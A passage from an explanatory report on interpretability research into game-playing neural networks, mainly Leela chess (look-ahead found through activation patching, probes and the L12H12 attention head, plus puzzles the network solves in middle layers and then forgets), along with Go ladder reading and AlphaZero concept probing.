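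Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path values to estimates of how good each move is. They also call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The comparison fits how targets strengthen routes and obstacles weaken them, but it fits less well when the agent chooses between two open routes, since one may win only because it connected first.

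### From boxes to chess pieces

The Sokoban agent shows that a network trained by trial and error can learn to form plans internally without a built-in search. It also shows that plans can compete without the network computing a separate value for each. A researcher who studied a chess network's decisions only by looking for a score for each line of play could miss this kind of mechanism.

Chess networks may not contain anything similar. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has about 1.3 million parameters, while the chess network T82 has roughly 100 million. The Sokoban network is also recurrent and carries its plan from one action to the next, which T82 does not. But Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent that isn't recurrent, so recurrence may not be essential.

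Sokoban plans are also unusually easy to find and check. The route lies on the same grid as the puzzle, each step has a natural place in the network, and the agent's later actions show whether it followed the plan. In chess, the opponent may reply unexpectedly to the first move, and a good player will then abandon the intended line, so the network may have represented a line that never appears on the board. A chess plan may also need a different continuation for each likely reply, which a single set of arrows on the board could not express.

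## Do later moves enter into Leela's choice of the present one?

In the puzzle from Jenner and colleagues described earlier, White sacrifices a knight on g6 so that a rook can give checkmate on h4. Black's king is on h8, and White's queen keeps it from escaping to g8. When Black's h7 pawn captures the knight, it opens the h-file, and the rook can move from d4 to h4. A person who found the sacrifice would probably give the rook move as the reason for it.

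Leela's network might choose the knight move without representing the rook move. It could have learned that knight checks against a cornered king often win, just as it could favour forks because of how they look on the board. To find out, Jenner and colleagues looked for information about the third move inside T82 while the network was choosing the first, then tested whether removing that information made the network less likely to choose the first move.

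### Positions that a weaker network gets wrong

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known principal variation of at least three moves. Rules of thumb are enough to solve many of these, so the researchers ran a much weaker network, with only 390,000 parameters, and discarded every puzzle in which it gave more than 10% probability to any move the player had to find.

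They also required Leela to give each of those moves a probability of at least 50%, because it is unclear which line to look for when Leela fails a puzzle. Finally, the weak network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, since the third move is hard to predict when the second is uncertain. About 22,500 puzzles passed all three filters.

These positions are unusual. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. Most positions in a normal game are quieter, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

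To patch activations, the researchers also needed a second version of each position in which the winning move no longer worked. They generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. A candidate qualified only if it cut Leela's probability for the original move to below 10% while lowering the weak network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. They threw out candidates that made the position much better for the player, since those often create an even stronger move elsewhere. They then chose the remaining candidate that changed the weak network's probabilities least.

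In the knight puzzle, the change is on h6, between h4 and the king on h8, so a piece there would block the rook's check. The change barely affects the weak network, but Leela no longer chooses to sacrifice the knight.

### The square where the third move lands

The researchers patched activations from the altered position into Leela's run on the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell.

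In the knight puzzle, the most important square changes across the layers. In an early layer it is h6, the only square where the two inputs differ. In the middle layers h4 becomes important, although the rook is still on d4. In late layers g6 matters most, as expected, because the knight move's logit depends directly on the final activations there.

The same pattern holds on average across the dataset. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the most damaging of the 61 squares left in each puzzle after excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's target. Patching these squares lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55. If Leela had given the knight move 80%, a fall of 1.88 would reduce it to 38%, and a fall of 0.55 would reduce it to 70%.

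Patching the square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect in puzzles where that square differed from the first move's target square. The researchers are unsure why. The reply may be too obvious to matter much, or hiding the opponent's best answer may not make the first move look any worse. They also do not know why the information is mostly on the squares where pieces land rather than the squares they leave.

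The third move's target square was also unusually important when the researchers measured the value output, Leela's estimated chance of winning, instead of the move's probability. This is unsurprising because both outputs use the same 15 layers, but it means that the continuation also affects the network's evaluation of the position.

### From h4 back to g6

Information on h4 can affect the knight move's logit only if attention carries it to one of the knight's two squares. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other.

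In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square (from h4 to g6 in the knight puzzle). This is one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the whole network, yet setting it to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to 18%. Setting L12H12's other 4,095 weights to zero together did much less damage.

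In most puzzles, though, removing the weight had a smaller effect, lowering the log odds by less than 1.5. In puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, removing the other 4,095 weights had a larger effect than removing this one. L12H12 seems to be an important route in some sacrifices, and there must be other routes.

The researchers also looked for signs that Leela computes the third move's consequences. They used the knight, bishop and rook heads described earlier, whose attention follows the way those pieces move. If the third move brings a rook to h4, rook heads could compute what it would attack from there. The researchers blocked these heads from carrying information out of the third move's target square, except to the square the piece would come from, so that the network could still represent the move itself. They ran this test on puzzles whose solutions continue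 beyond the third move, so that there would be further consequences to compute.

In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for the wrong type of piece, or the right heads at a random square, had little effect. So the information leaving the third move's target square depends on which piece will move there, even though that piece is still elsewhere on the board.

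### Reading the third move from the activations

Patching shows that the third move's target square holds something important, but not that it identifies the third move. For that, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on L12H12. It starts with *t*₁, the first move's target, and gives every square *y* a score for being *t*₃, the third move's target:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\big((U h_y) \cdot (V h_{t_1})\big)$$

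Here *h* is a square's list of activations, and *U* and *V* are learned matrices that shrink each list from 768 numbers to 32. (The formula omits a constant that cancels in the softmax.) A second step uses the same kind of formula, with separate matrices, to find the square the piece comes from. In the knight puzzle, a perfect probe would start from g6, find h4, and then d4.

On puzzles not used in training, the probe's accuracy reached 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe evidently relies on what the trained network computes. Guessing among 64 squares would give only 1.6%, so the board alone also contains some information about the answer.

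### What kind of reason is this?

This report defines a reason as a consideration that the network represents, that counts for or against a move, and that helps cause the choice. The continuation comes close to meeting all three conditions. A probe can identify the third move, corrupting the activations on its target square makes the first move less likely, and at least one attention head carries information between the target squares of the two moves.

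The third move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's target matters more after layer 12. This order also fits the idea that the later move influences the choice of the first. The information on h4 is more like the toy network's *F*, the record of a fork, than its margin *d*. It makes a particular move more attractive but does not by itself determine which move is ahead. Sandmann and colleagues found the same signs even in puzzles where Leela plays the wrong move.

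The patch replaces all 768 numbers on h4, while the probe uses only part of the information in them, so the patch may have changed the choice through information that the probe does not use. For example, the numbers that affected the choice might encode that no black piece guards h4, rather than that the rook is going there. The experiment with the piece heads is some evidence against this, because a general fact about h4 should not depend so heavily on the heads for one type of piece. To test this further, a researcher could swap only the directions that the probe uses and check whether the first move's log odds change as much.

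### Fifth and seventh moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports similar tests on longer lines in the same network. It sorts the puzzles by where the moves land. In a puzzle of type 112, the first two moves land on one square and the third lands on another, as in the knight puzzle. In type 123, all three land on different squares. In a five-move puzzle of type 11223, both of the opponent's moves are captures, each on the square where the player has just moved.

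Patching the fifth move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move in most types of five-move puzzle. The effect varied widely between types and depended largely on the last three moves.

| Last three moves | Example | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
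| All three moves land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| The player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | 11233 | Barely visible |

The third move follows the same order in three-move puzzles, with type 112 showing the largest effect and type 122 the smallest. Cruz concludes that Leela probably handles the third and fifth moves with similar machinery. The head L12H12 supports this, since in type 11223 it carries information from the fifth move's square to the squares of the first and third moves. The rule has exceptions, and one type, 12334, does not fit Cruz's account of the head.

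The seventh move seems to be about the limit of the network's look-ahead. Cruz collected 2,200 puzzles with seven-move solutions, using looser filters because there were so few. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect in most types of puzzle, and in the type he examined most closely, a probe identified the square only slightly more accurately than it did in a random network.

Even for the third move, no single mechanism accounts for every puzzle. Patching L12H12 lowered the log odds by 0.73 on average in type 112, the largest effect of any head in any three-move type. Its effect was smaller in the other types, and in types 122 and 123 no head stood out. L12H12 also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, matters more in the rest.

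Cruz's probes could also find the opponent's moves, although patching the squares of those moves had little direct effect. The network may use this information in a way that patching one square at a time cannot detect, or it may not use it at all. If it does not, the network would represent the opponent's replies, but they would not be reasons for anything.

### Does Leela compare continuations?

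Search involves considering several lines and comparing them. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line per puzzle and say they did not test whether the network compares lines. A network could look ahead without really searching, by following one promising line and falling back on some safe move if that line failed.

Cruz looked for positions in which Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, A and B, and at least 70% to the next two moves in each line. He excluded checkmates and lines whose key squares overlapped. Out of more than four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

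Patching the square where B's third move lands often made Leela more likely to play A, and patching the square where A's third move lands often made it more likely to play B. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line and varied between types of puzzle, some of which had only a few dozen examples. Cruz takes the result as evidence that the network considers several lines at once.

It is good evidence that Leela can represent two continuations in the same position, but not that the network compares them. A move's probability can rise just because another move's logit has fallen, so disrupting the continuation of move B would make move A more likely even if the network scored the two moves separately.

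A better measure would be the margin between A and a third move, C, that has nothing to do with B. If Leela scores its moves separately, spoiling B's continuation should not change that margin. If the margin does change, the network's assessment of A or C depends on B.

The attention patterns mostly suggest that Leela scores each line separately. In the positions with two lines, L12H12 carried information from A's third move to A's first move and from B's third move to B's first move, but no significant information between the lines. Cruz did see information move between lines in positions he constructed by hand, where two different first moves both led to checkmate. However, he could find no such positions among the Lichess puzzles, and Leela sometimes chose neither checkmate, so they are weak evidence about its normal play.

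L12H12 also links the third and first moves of the correct line in puzzles where Leela prefers a different first move. Leela can therefore represent the continuation and send that information to the square where it could affect the choice, but whatever favours the other move can still outweigh it. We can't predict Leela's move just from knowing that L12H12 is active.

Cruz also examined ten puzzles in which the first move allows two different checkmates on the third move. In the one puzzle he shows, both checkmates supported the first move. This may be another case of overdetermination, like the fork and the won pawn in the toy network. If so, removing one checkmate would change little.

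### Reading ladders in Go

A network can also respond to what would happen many moves later without representing those moves in a way that affects its choice. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) describes an example in Leela Zero, the Go program that inspired the chess engine's name. The two programs have separate networks, and Leela Zero's is convolutional.

A ladder is a sequence in which the attacker threatens to capture a group of stones at every turn. The defender keeps extending the group, and the stones form a staircase across the board until they reach the edge and the attacker captures the group. But if one of the defender's stones already lies in the staircase's path, the group can connect to it and escape, so starting the ladder is usually a mistake. Beginners learn to check for this by playing out the ladder in their heads, sometimes for dozens of moves.

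Du made 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether such a stone, called a ladder breaker, was present. The typical probability Leela Zero gave to continuing the ladder fell from 39.7% without the breaker to 3.4% with it, so the network clearly took the far-off stone into account.

Most of the effect on the choice came from channel 118. Copying its values in the first five layers from the position with the ladder breaker into the position without it produced 79.9% of the fall in log probability. The next most important channel produced 15.7%. Some of the network's other channels seemed to show the ladder being played out when Du plotted them on the board, but patching showed that they had no effect on the choice.

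Information in Leela Zero can travel only two points per layer in each direction. In one of Du's examples, information about the breaker needed at least four layers to reach the ladder move, and the network reached its verdict at about the same point. That leaves no layers for playing out the sequence step by step. Channel 118 also behaved almost identically after Du moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder. The channel seems to mark a stone in a certain direction, and later layers seem to use that mark if there is a ladder. Du concludes that the network reads ladders with simple heuristics rather than internal search.

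The chess results are stronger evidence than the plots that looked like a ladder, because Jenner and colleagues showed that their candidate squares affect the choice. But the chess network may use a shortcut like the Go network's. In the knight puzzle, h4 may matter as a ladder breaker does in Go, as one more fact about the present board that the network has learned to detect.

### Look-ahead or a familiar pattern?

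Many experienced players would find the knight sacrifice without calculating, because they know the pattern: a king on h8, a queen covering g8, a knight that can reach g6 and a rook that can reach the h-file. A network could learn the same pattern from examples, along with its exceptions. The sacrifice fails if a black knight on g2 guards h4, or if a black bishop on d2 can block the check on h6.

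Such a network would have to collect information about h4, because the pattern depends on whether the rook can safely go there. Patching h4 would then make the network less likely to play the knight move, some attention head would have to carry the information to g6, and a probe could learn that h4 comes next. On this view, the experiments show that the network has the information it needs but not how the network obtained it. Cruz acknowledges the problem too, saying he cannot determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

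The two explanations predict different behaviour in unfamiliar positions. Suppose no game in the training data featured a bishop dropping back to block this checkmate. A network that looks ahead could still represent the position after the rook move and find the block, using what it has learned about bishops and checks in general. A network that had only memorised the pattern would sacrifice the knight for nothing.

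Erik Jenner replies that simple patterns and general algorithms lie on a spectrum. At one end, a network might learn the sacrifice only for these exact squares. It might then learn to recognise the mirror image, with the king on a8. More generally, it might learn that the pawn on h7 does not really protect g6, because the pawn is effectively pinned and moving it opens the file. That would also cover captures on g6 by other pieces. Further generalisation eventually leads to a pure search algorithm that works in any position. Jenner guesses that Leela is somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads help with future moves in a wide range of positions.

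Even if no sharp boundary separates pattern recognition from a general algorithm, it seems that plain pattern recognition would produce the same results in the patching of h4 and in the probe. The piece heads are harder to explain with a narrow pattern, since the same heads are involved across thousands of different puzzles. Cruz's finding that L12H12 responds to the same sequence of landing squares whether it begins at the first move or the third also suggests that the network reuses a mechanism. But this mechanism works best after sacrifices and before checkmates, and a general algorithm would probably depend less on the type of tactic.

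One possible experiment would train a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position leads to a forced checkmate, but leave one tactical theme out of the checkmate examples. The network would still learn to play moves that use that theme. If it also correctly predicted that they led to checkmate, it would probably be following the line to its end. Jenner expects the result to depend on how broad the missing theme is and how much computation the two tasks share, so the experiment might only show where on the spectrum the network lies.

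The answer would change how we describe Leela's reason for the sacrifice. If the network follows the line, its reason is that the rook will give checkmate on h4. If it recognises a pattern, its reason is that this sacrifice tends to work when the pieces are arranged this way, with the rook able to reach h4. In either case, information about h4 raises the knight move's score.

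## When does Leela's choice settle, and can a solution it has found be lost?

In the knight puzzle, Leela represents something about the rook's later move to h4 and plays the sacrifice that makes that move possible. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles in which the same network, T82, shows the same signs of look-ahead but plays a different move. They identified these puzzles by reading the network's move preference after every layer, a method that also shows how late its choice usually forms.

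### Reading a move from the middle of the network

A logit lens passes a middle layer's activations through the final output stage to see which move they would favour. In many language models, each layer simply adds its correction to the residual stream, so a researcher can skip the later layers. T82 also rescales the stream twice in every layer:

$$h' = \operatorname{norm}\big(k h + \operatorname{Att}(h)\big), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \operatorname{norm}\big(k h' + \operatorname{FF}(h')\big)$$

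Att and FF are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps, and *k* is a constant of about 2.34. Norm gives each square's list of numbers a standard average and spread, then applies learned scales. Activations that skipped all the later rescaling would reach the output stage in a form it does not normally receive.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore set Att and FF to zero in every later layer and remove the constants those layers would have added, but keep the rescaling. The output stage then processes all 64 squares as usual and gives a probability for every legal move. These probabilities show how T82 would play if its later layers contributed nothing. Keeping some of the constants changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

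To check that such readings are meaningful, the researchers entered each shortened network in a tournament. Every pair of networks played from 200 opening positions, once with each colour, and each network always played its top move. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.

| Layers used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| Up to layer 0 | 609 |
| Up to layer 5 | 993 |
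| Up to layer 10 | 1082 |
| Up to layer 11 | 1117 |
| Up to layer 12 | 1356 |
| Up to layer 13 | 1670 |
| All 15 | 2268 |

The five layers after layer 5 together add only 89 Elo points, while the final layer alone adds 598. A player rated 598 points above an opponent should take about 97% of the game points. The blitz ratings of Lichess bots using the shortened networks also rose late, from 860 at layer 10 to 1482 at layer 13, and the full network reached 2099.

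### The ranking changes late

A network could improve with depth by becoming surer of a choice it made early on. To see whether T82 does this, Sandmann and colleagues compared each layer's ranking of the moves with the final ranking, using 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. Their measure was Kendall's rank correlation,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where *C* is the number of pairs of moves that both rankings put in the same order, and *D* is the number that they put in opposite orders. If one layer ranks knight, rook, king and the final layer ranks rook, knight, king, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so *τ* is 1/3. Unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

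The typical correlation was negative in the early layers and stayed low until around layer 12, when it rose sharply. The result was nearly the same when the researchers counted only moves that ranked in the top five at some layer, which removes possible noise from moves ranked low throughout. The probabilities were also about as spread out in the middle layers as at the end. The middle layers therefore have definite preferences, but these often differ from the final layer's. In a minority of positions, the reading settles on the final choice much earlier.

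In the knight puzzle, the lens's top move before layer 0, when no information has yet moved between squares, is a knight move to e6 rather than the knight sacrifice. At layer 0, the top move is a queen check on g8, with a probability of 40.0%. By layer 4, it is a rook move to c4 that attacks the black queen, with 69.4%, while the sacrifice has only 0.1%. The rook move stays on top through layer 8. The sacrifice overtakes it at layer 9 with only 14.7%, then rises to 16.2%, 35.3% and 53.1% over the next three layers. It drops to 33.2% at layer 13 as a quiet pawn move to h4 becomes more probable, but finishes at 70.7%.

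The largest proportional rise in those three layers comes between layers 10 and 11. This fits the patching experiments of Jenner and colleagues, in which the third move's target square mattered most around those layers. The lens also shows that the network favoured another reasonable-looking move before this information took effect.

### Puzzles solved and then forgotten

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct move ranks first at some middle layer but not in the final output. In one example, Black can force checkmate in two moves, starting with a queen capture on f1. The table gives the lens probabilities for that capture, another queen capture and two quiet queen moves.

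| Layer | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen takes h2 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 59.3% | 25.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Final | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

Leela retreats the queen to c8, which loses, even though the winning capture is the top move at every layer from 0 to 13. The lead at layer 0 is weak evidence that the network had found the checkmate, because four different queen captures share 98% of the probability there, and the network may just favour captures. Layer 12 provides better evidence, because by then the winning capture is far more probable than the others.

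To find more cases, the researchers filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the correct earlier moves had been played. This excluded puzzles that Leela could not continue correctly even when given the first move. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved under similar filters.

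In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning the player's material falls below its starting value at some point in the line. The correct first move gives check in 76.9% of them and captures something in 77.9%. In 68.3%, Leela plays a quiet move instead. Sacrifices are also more common among forgotten puzzles in the less selective set of 10,000 that Ruoss and colleagues used, where 57% of forgotten puzzles and 26% of solved ones involve a sacrifice. Four other Leela networks of various sizes forget puzzles too.

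In some forgotten puzzles, the correct move loses only narrowly. In another mate in two, the winning queen sacrifice finishes with 35.99% and a pawn move with 36.12%. These probabilities barely differ from those in a solved puzzle, but the sacrifice no longer ranks first.

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the final layer's attention step, so it drops from first place in the feed-forward step that follows. Since only attention moves information between squares, the information that causes this drop must already be on the squares involved.

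### Look-ahead still works in these puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three main experiments of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles to test whether the middle layers had used look-ahead to pick the winning moves. The early preference for captures suggests they might not have. The target square of the third move was again unusually important in the middle and late layers, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Zeroing the one weight in L12H12 that links the third move's target to the first move's target lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. In the mate in two above, it cut the final probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

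These results show that the later move still influences the output. To test whether the middle layers needed that move to solve the puzzles, the researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had a clear effect and the correct move ranked first at layer 13. They removed attention weights and read the lens at layer 13 again.

| Attention weights removed | Correct move no longer on top |
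|---|---|
| The look-ahead weight in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The look-ahead weights in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other weight in each of those two heads | 7.5% |

L13H3, another look-ahead head that Cruz identified, partly makes up for the loss of L12H12. The comparison rows matter because the correct move's median probability was only 39% and its lead was often small, so even an unrelated disturbance could sometimes remove that lead.

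In more than half of these puzzles, the correct move was still ranked first after the researchers removed both weights. Sandmann and colleagues point out that information about the third move may have reached the correct move by other routes, and they treat the percentages as lower bounds. But the network may also have favoured some of those moves for simpler reasons. The experiment shows that look-ahead helped produce a substantial share of the lost solutions, but not that it produced all of them.

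### Why the value output prefers the correct move

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output gives the player a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move its policy chooses. In the mate in two, it gives a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture on f1 and 0.3% after the retreat to c8.

The comparison uses two additional runs of the network, each on the position after one of the moves, so it doesn't show that the network has identified the capture as winning when it chooses the retreat. In the original position, the value output gives Black only a 1.4% chance of winning, so it doesn't reflect the checkmate either. It indicates a win only when the network is run on the position after the capture.

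The same is true on average. In the original positions of the forgotten puzzles, the value output's mean probabilities are 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the correct move, the mean win probability rises to 75.6%. In solved puzzles, it is already 63.0% before the move.

The 21.6% is close to what one would expect if the player chose moves according to Leela's own policy. The value of a position under a policy should be the average value after each move, weighted by the policy's probability of playing it:

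$$\hat V(s) = \sum_a p_a \, V(s \to a)$$

For the chance of a win, this average is 23.0% across the forgotten puzzles. The correct move accounts for more than half of it, because the policy gives that move a mean probability of 16.9% and the value output estimates that it wins about three quarters of the time. The two outputs therefore mostly agree within a single run. They disagree when a program tries the moves and compares the resulting positions, which is one reason choosing by value can solve puzzles that the policy's top move gets wrong.

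### A late shift towards safety

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers had learned to prefer safe moves. This would usually be sensible, since in most positions a player who gives up a queen loses. To measure the preference, they used the handcrafted evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, including king safety and the threats each side poses. Write *c*(*s*) for the value of one such term in position *s*, and *s*ₐ for the position after move *a*. The concept preference of layer *ℓ* is

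$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_a p_{\ell,a}\,\big[c(s_a) - c(s)\big]$$

where *p*ₗ,ₐ is the probability that the lens gives to move *a* at that layer. This is the average change in the term if someone picked moves at random according to the layer's probabilities.

Suppose the knight move in the invented position from earlier lowers the player's king safety by 30 centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, while the rook move raises it by 10 and the king move by 20. With probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, the preference is −15.7 centipawns. If a later layer changed the probabilities to 20%, 30% and 50%, the preference would become +7. It can change without any change in how the network represents king safety, because it depends only on which moves the layer favours.

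In the early and middle layers, T82 favours moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The later layers give more weight to protecting T82's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. By the end, the four preferences have similar values, so even the final layers don't favour defence over attack.

The researchers then tried to reverse this shift by steering. For each concept and layer, they calculated which small changes to the activations would most increase the full network's preference for the concept, and averaged the result over positions from ordinary play. Calling that average *g*, the intervention is

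$$h' = h + \alpha\, m \,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

where *m* is the average size of the layer's activations, and a negative *α* pushes the network away from the concept. They chose the best strength for each concept and layer on half of the 10,000 puzzles and measured its effect on the other half, repeating this with 200 random splits.

Without steering, Leela solved 88.6% of the puzzles. The best result, 92.4%, came from steering the network at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats. Across the full set, Leela then solved 519 puzzles it had failed without steering and failed 129 it had solved. With the same settings, it also solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, none of which the researchers had used to choose the steering direction or strength. Steering the network to give less weight to its own king's safety also helped, as did steering towards threats and the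 exposure of the opponent's king.

### Was Leela trained to forget?

Leela's policy learned to predict the results of search, so it might be reproducing searches that had missed these sacrifices. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in Leela's training, with its original settings, on each forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

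These positions probably never appeared in training, but if they had, the training target would have strongly favoured the solution. In 77.5% of cases, the reading at layer 13 was closer to that target than the final output was, by the measure used to train the policy. The most likely explanation is that the final layer applies a learned pattern that worked well in training but fails in these rare positions.

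Removing the final layer would still make Leela weaker overall, because that layer adds 598 rating points. The researchers also ran the full engine with its search guided by either the layer 13 policy or the final one. With enough search, the engine solved forgotten puzzles under either policy, but it needed more search with the final policy. The final policy helped on puzzles that Leela already solved.

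### Did the network ever choose the winning move?

The lens gets its 88.3% for the capture on f1 by passing layer 12's activations directly to the output stage, skipping the later layers. The full network never computes that probability in a normal run. The lens could also miss a preference that a middle layer stores in a form the output stage cannot use. Some of the late change in the rankings might then come from later layers converting an existing preference into a usable form, rather than forming a new one.

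A researcher could train a small translator for each layer to correct for this. Existing methods train the translator to match the final output, which would tend to hide the disagreements that define a forgotten puzzle, so Sandmann and colleagues avoided them. The steady rise in playing strength shows that their simpler lens picks up useful information. The set of forgotten puzzles also barely changed when they kept the constants. The look-ahead tests support the link between the lens readings and the network's calculations, at least at layer 13.

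This evidence does not show that the layer 12 reading is a decision variable, since the later layers may not use it as one. There are also 16 readings, one at the input and one after each of the 15 layers, so the correct move has many chances to rank first briefly. "Solved and then forgotten" may therefore be too strong for some of these puzzles. In the clearest cases, the network had computed information that favoured the winning move, and later steps favoured another move more.

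### Does steering identify the cause?

An intervention can correct a mistake without reversing its cause. In the toy network, a move A that wins a pawn but exposes the king has a margin of −0.75, so the network plays B. Setting *F* to 1 raises the margin to 1.25 and makes the network play A, even though a missing fork was not the reason it had played B. Similarly, an intervention that favours bolder play could make Leela play sacrifices that it had passed over for some other reason.

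Fifty random directions, used as a control, did much worse on average, so merely disturbing the network does not explain the improvement. The researchers calculated the steering directions from ordinary positions, so the directions could not simply encode the puzzle answers. The effect was also largest at layer 13, just before the final layer, where most of the forgetting happens.

But the same steering solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, along with 62.4% of the forgotten ones. These percentages imply that roughly 240 of the 519 gains came from puzzles with no lost solution to restore. Lichess puzzles often reward sacrifices, so anything that makes the network bolder should help with both groups. The higher success rate on forgotten puzzles fits the safety explanation, but it could also be because the network was already closer to choosing the correct move in those puzzles.

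The push was also large. At −0.5, the best strength for the full set, the added direction was half as long as the layer's average activations. Grant and colleagues showed that a push of that kind can take a network into states that never occur in play and change its output through an unusual route. A more specific test would identify what the final feed-forward step adds along the safety direction in each forgotten puzzle and remove only that. If the winning move then returned to the top, that would be much stronger evidence that a preference for safety had displaced it.

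It is also unclear what the network treats as safety. People designed Stockfish's terms, and the experiment scores them immediately after a move, before a sacrifice can bring any benefit. Giving up a piece might both increase the opponent's threats and reduce the player's material, so a direction based on threats could partly reflect a tendency to avoid losing material. Sandmann and colleagues also tried Stockfish's other terms. Some improved the results, but the terms most directly related to safety had the largest and most consistent effects. They acknowledge that the network may use features that don't match any of these terms, and that they have not found how it implements the preference.

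### A reason that loses

Davidson's distinction concerned people who have a reason for an action but do it for a different reason. In a forgotten puzzle, Leela has a reason for the correct move but plays a different one. The reason can still affect the choice, since disrupting the information about the continuation makes the correct move even less likely. Similarly, the exposed king in the toy network counted against a fork without preventing it.

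In the mate in two, the reason for the winning capture seems to have been outweighed rather than erased, at least in the last step. A rook move to d2 has less than 1% probability at every layer, so it can serve as a baseline. Between layer 13 and the final output, the capture's margin over the rook move fell only from about 3.9 to 3.3, while the margin of the queen's retreat to c8 rose from about 1.4 to 5.1. The capture lost its lead mainly because the final layer raised the scores of quiet alternatives, although the capture had already lost much of its advantage at layer 13.

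It is harder to tell whether Leela also had a reason for the quiet move. The later layers may detect a real threat on the board and count it against the sacrifice, in which case one reason outweighed another. Or they may make quiet moves more likely whatever the threats, more like the toy network's constant −0.25, which causes a choice without representing anything about the position. Steering cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it adds the same direction in every position and could offset either one. A better test would be to remove the supposed threat from the board while leaving the checkmate intact. If caution about that threat was the reason, the winning move should become more likely.

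## Which chess concepts separate the chosen line from the rejected one?

Sandmann and colleagues described Leela's late shift in Stockfish's terms, which may not match anything the network represents. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested which human concepts AlphaZero's network represents. AlphaZero learned only from self-play, and they note in the journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), that nothing in its training rewarded human-like play.

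The researchers defined a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. They took material, mobility, king safety and similar concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation code and wrote 116 more, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure. They drew positions from 100,000 human games and recorded the 16,384 numbers that AlphaZero computes after each of its 20 main layers. They fitted a linear probe for each concept at each layer and at many points in training, with a penalty that pushed most of the probe's weights to zero. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of probe to the raw input and also trained probes to predict random numbers.

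Probes could read many concepts more easily from AlphaZero's inner layers than from the input, so the network had computed something that made those concepts accessible. The probes rarely read a concept perfectly. Many concepts became readable at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was changing fastest, and a second training run developed in much the same way.

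McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from the human concepts. Material was the main predictor early in training, while king safety and mobility became important much later. These results don't establish AlphaZero's reasons at each stage, because the concept values come from code applied to the board, not from the network's activations. Suppose the value output depended only on mobility, and players with mobile pieces also tended to have safe kings. King safety would then help to predict the value even if the network ignored it.

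The probes do not show that the network uses a concept either. A concept can be readable without affecting the move, as the won pawn was in the toy network. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probing measures correlation, not causation.

### Starting from the preference

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, took the opposite approach. They started with two lines of play, one that AlphaZero's search preferred and one it did not, and looked for a direction in the network's activations that separated them. They published a revised version as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

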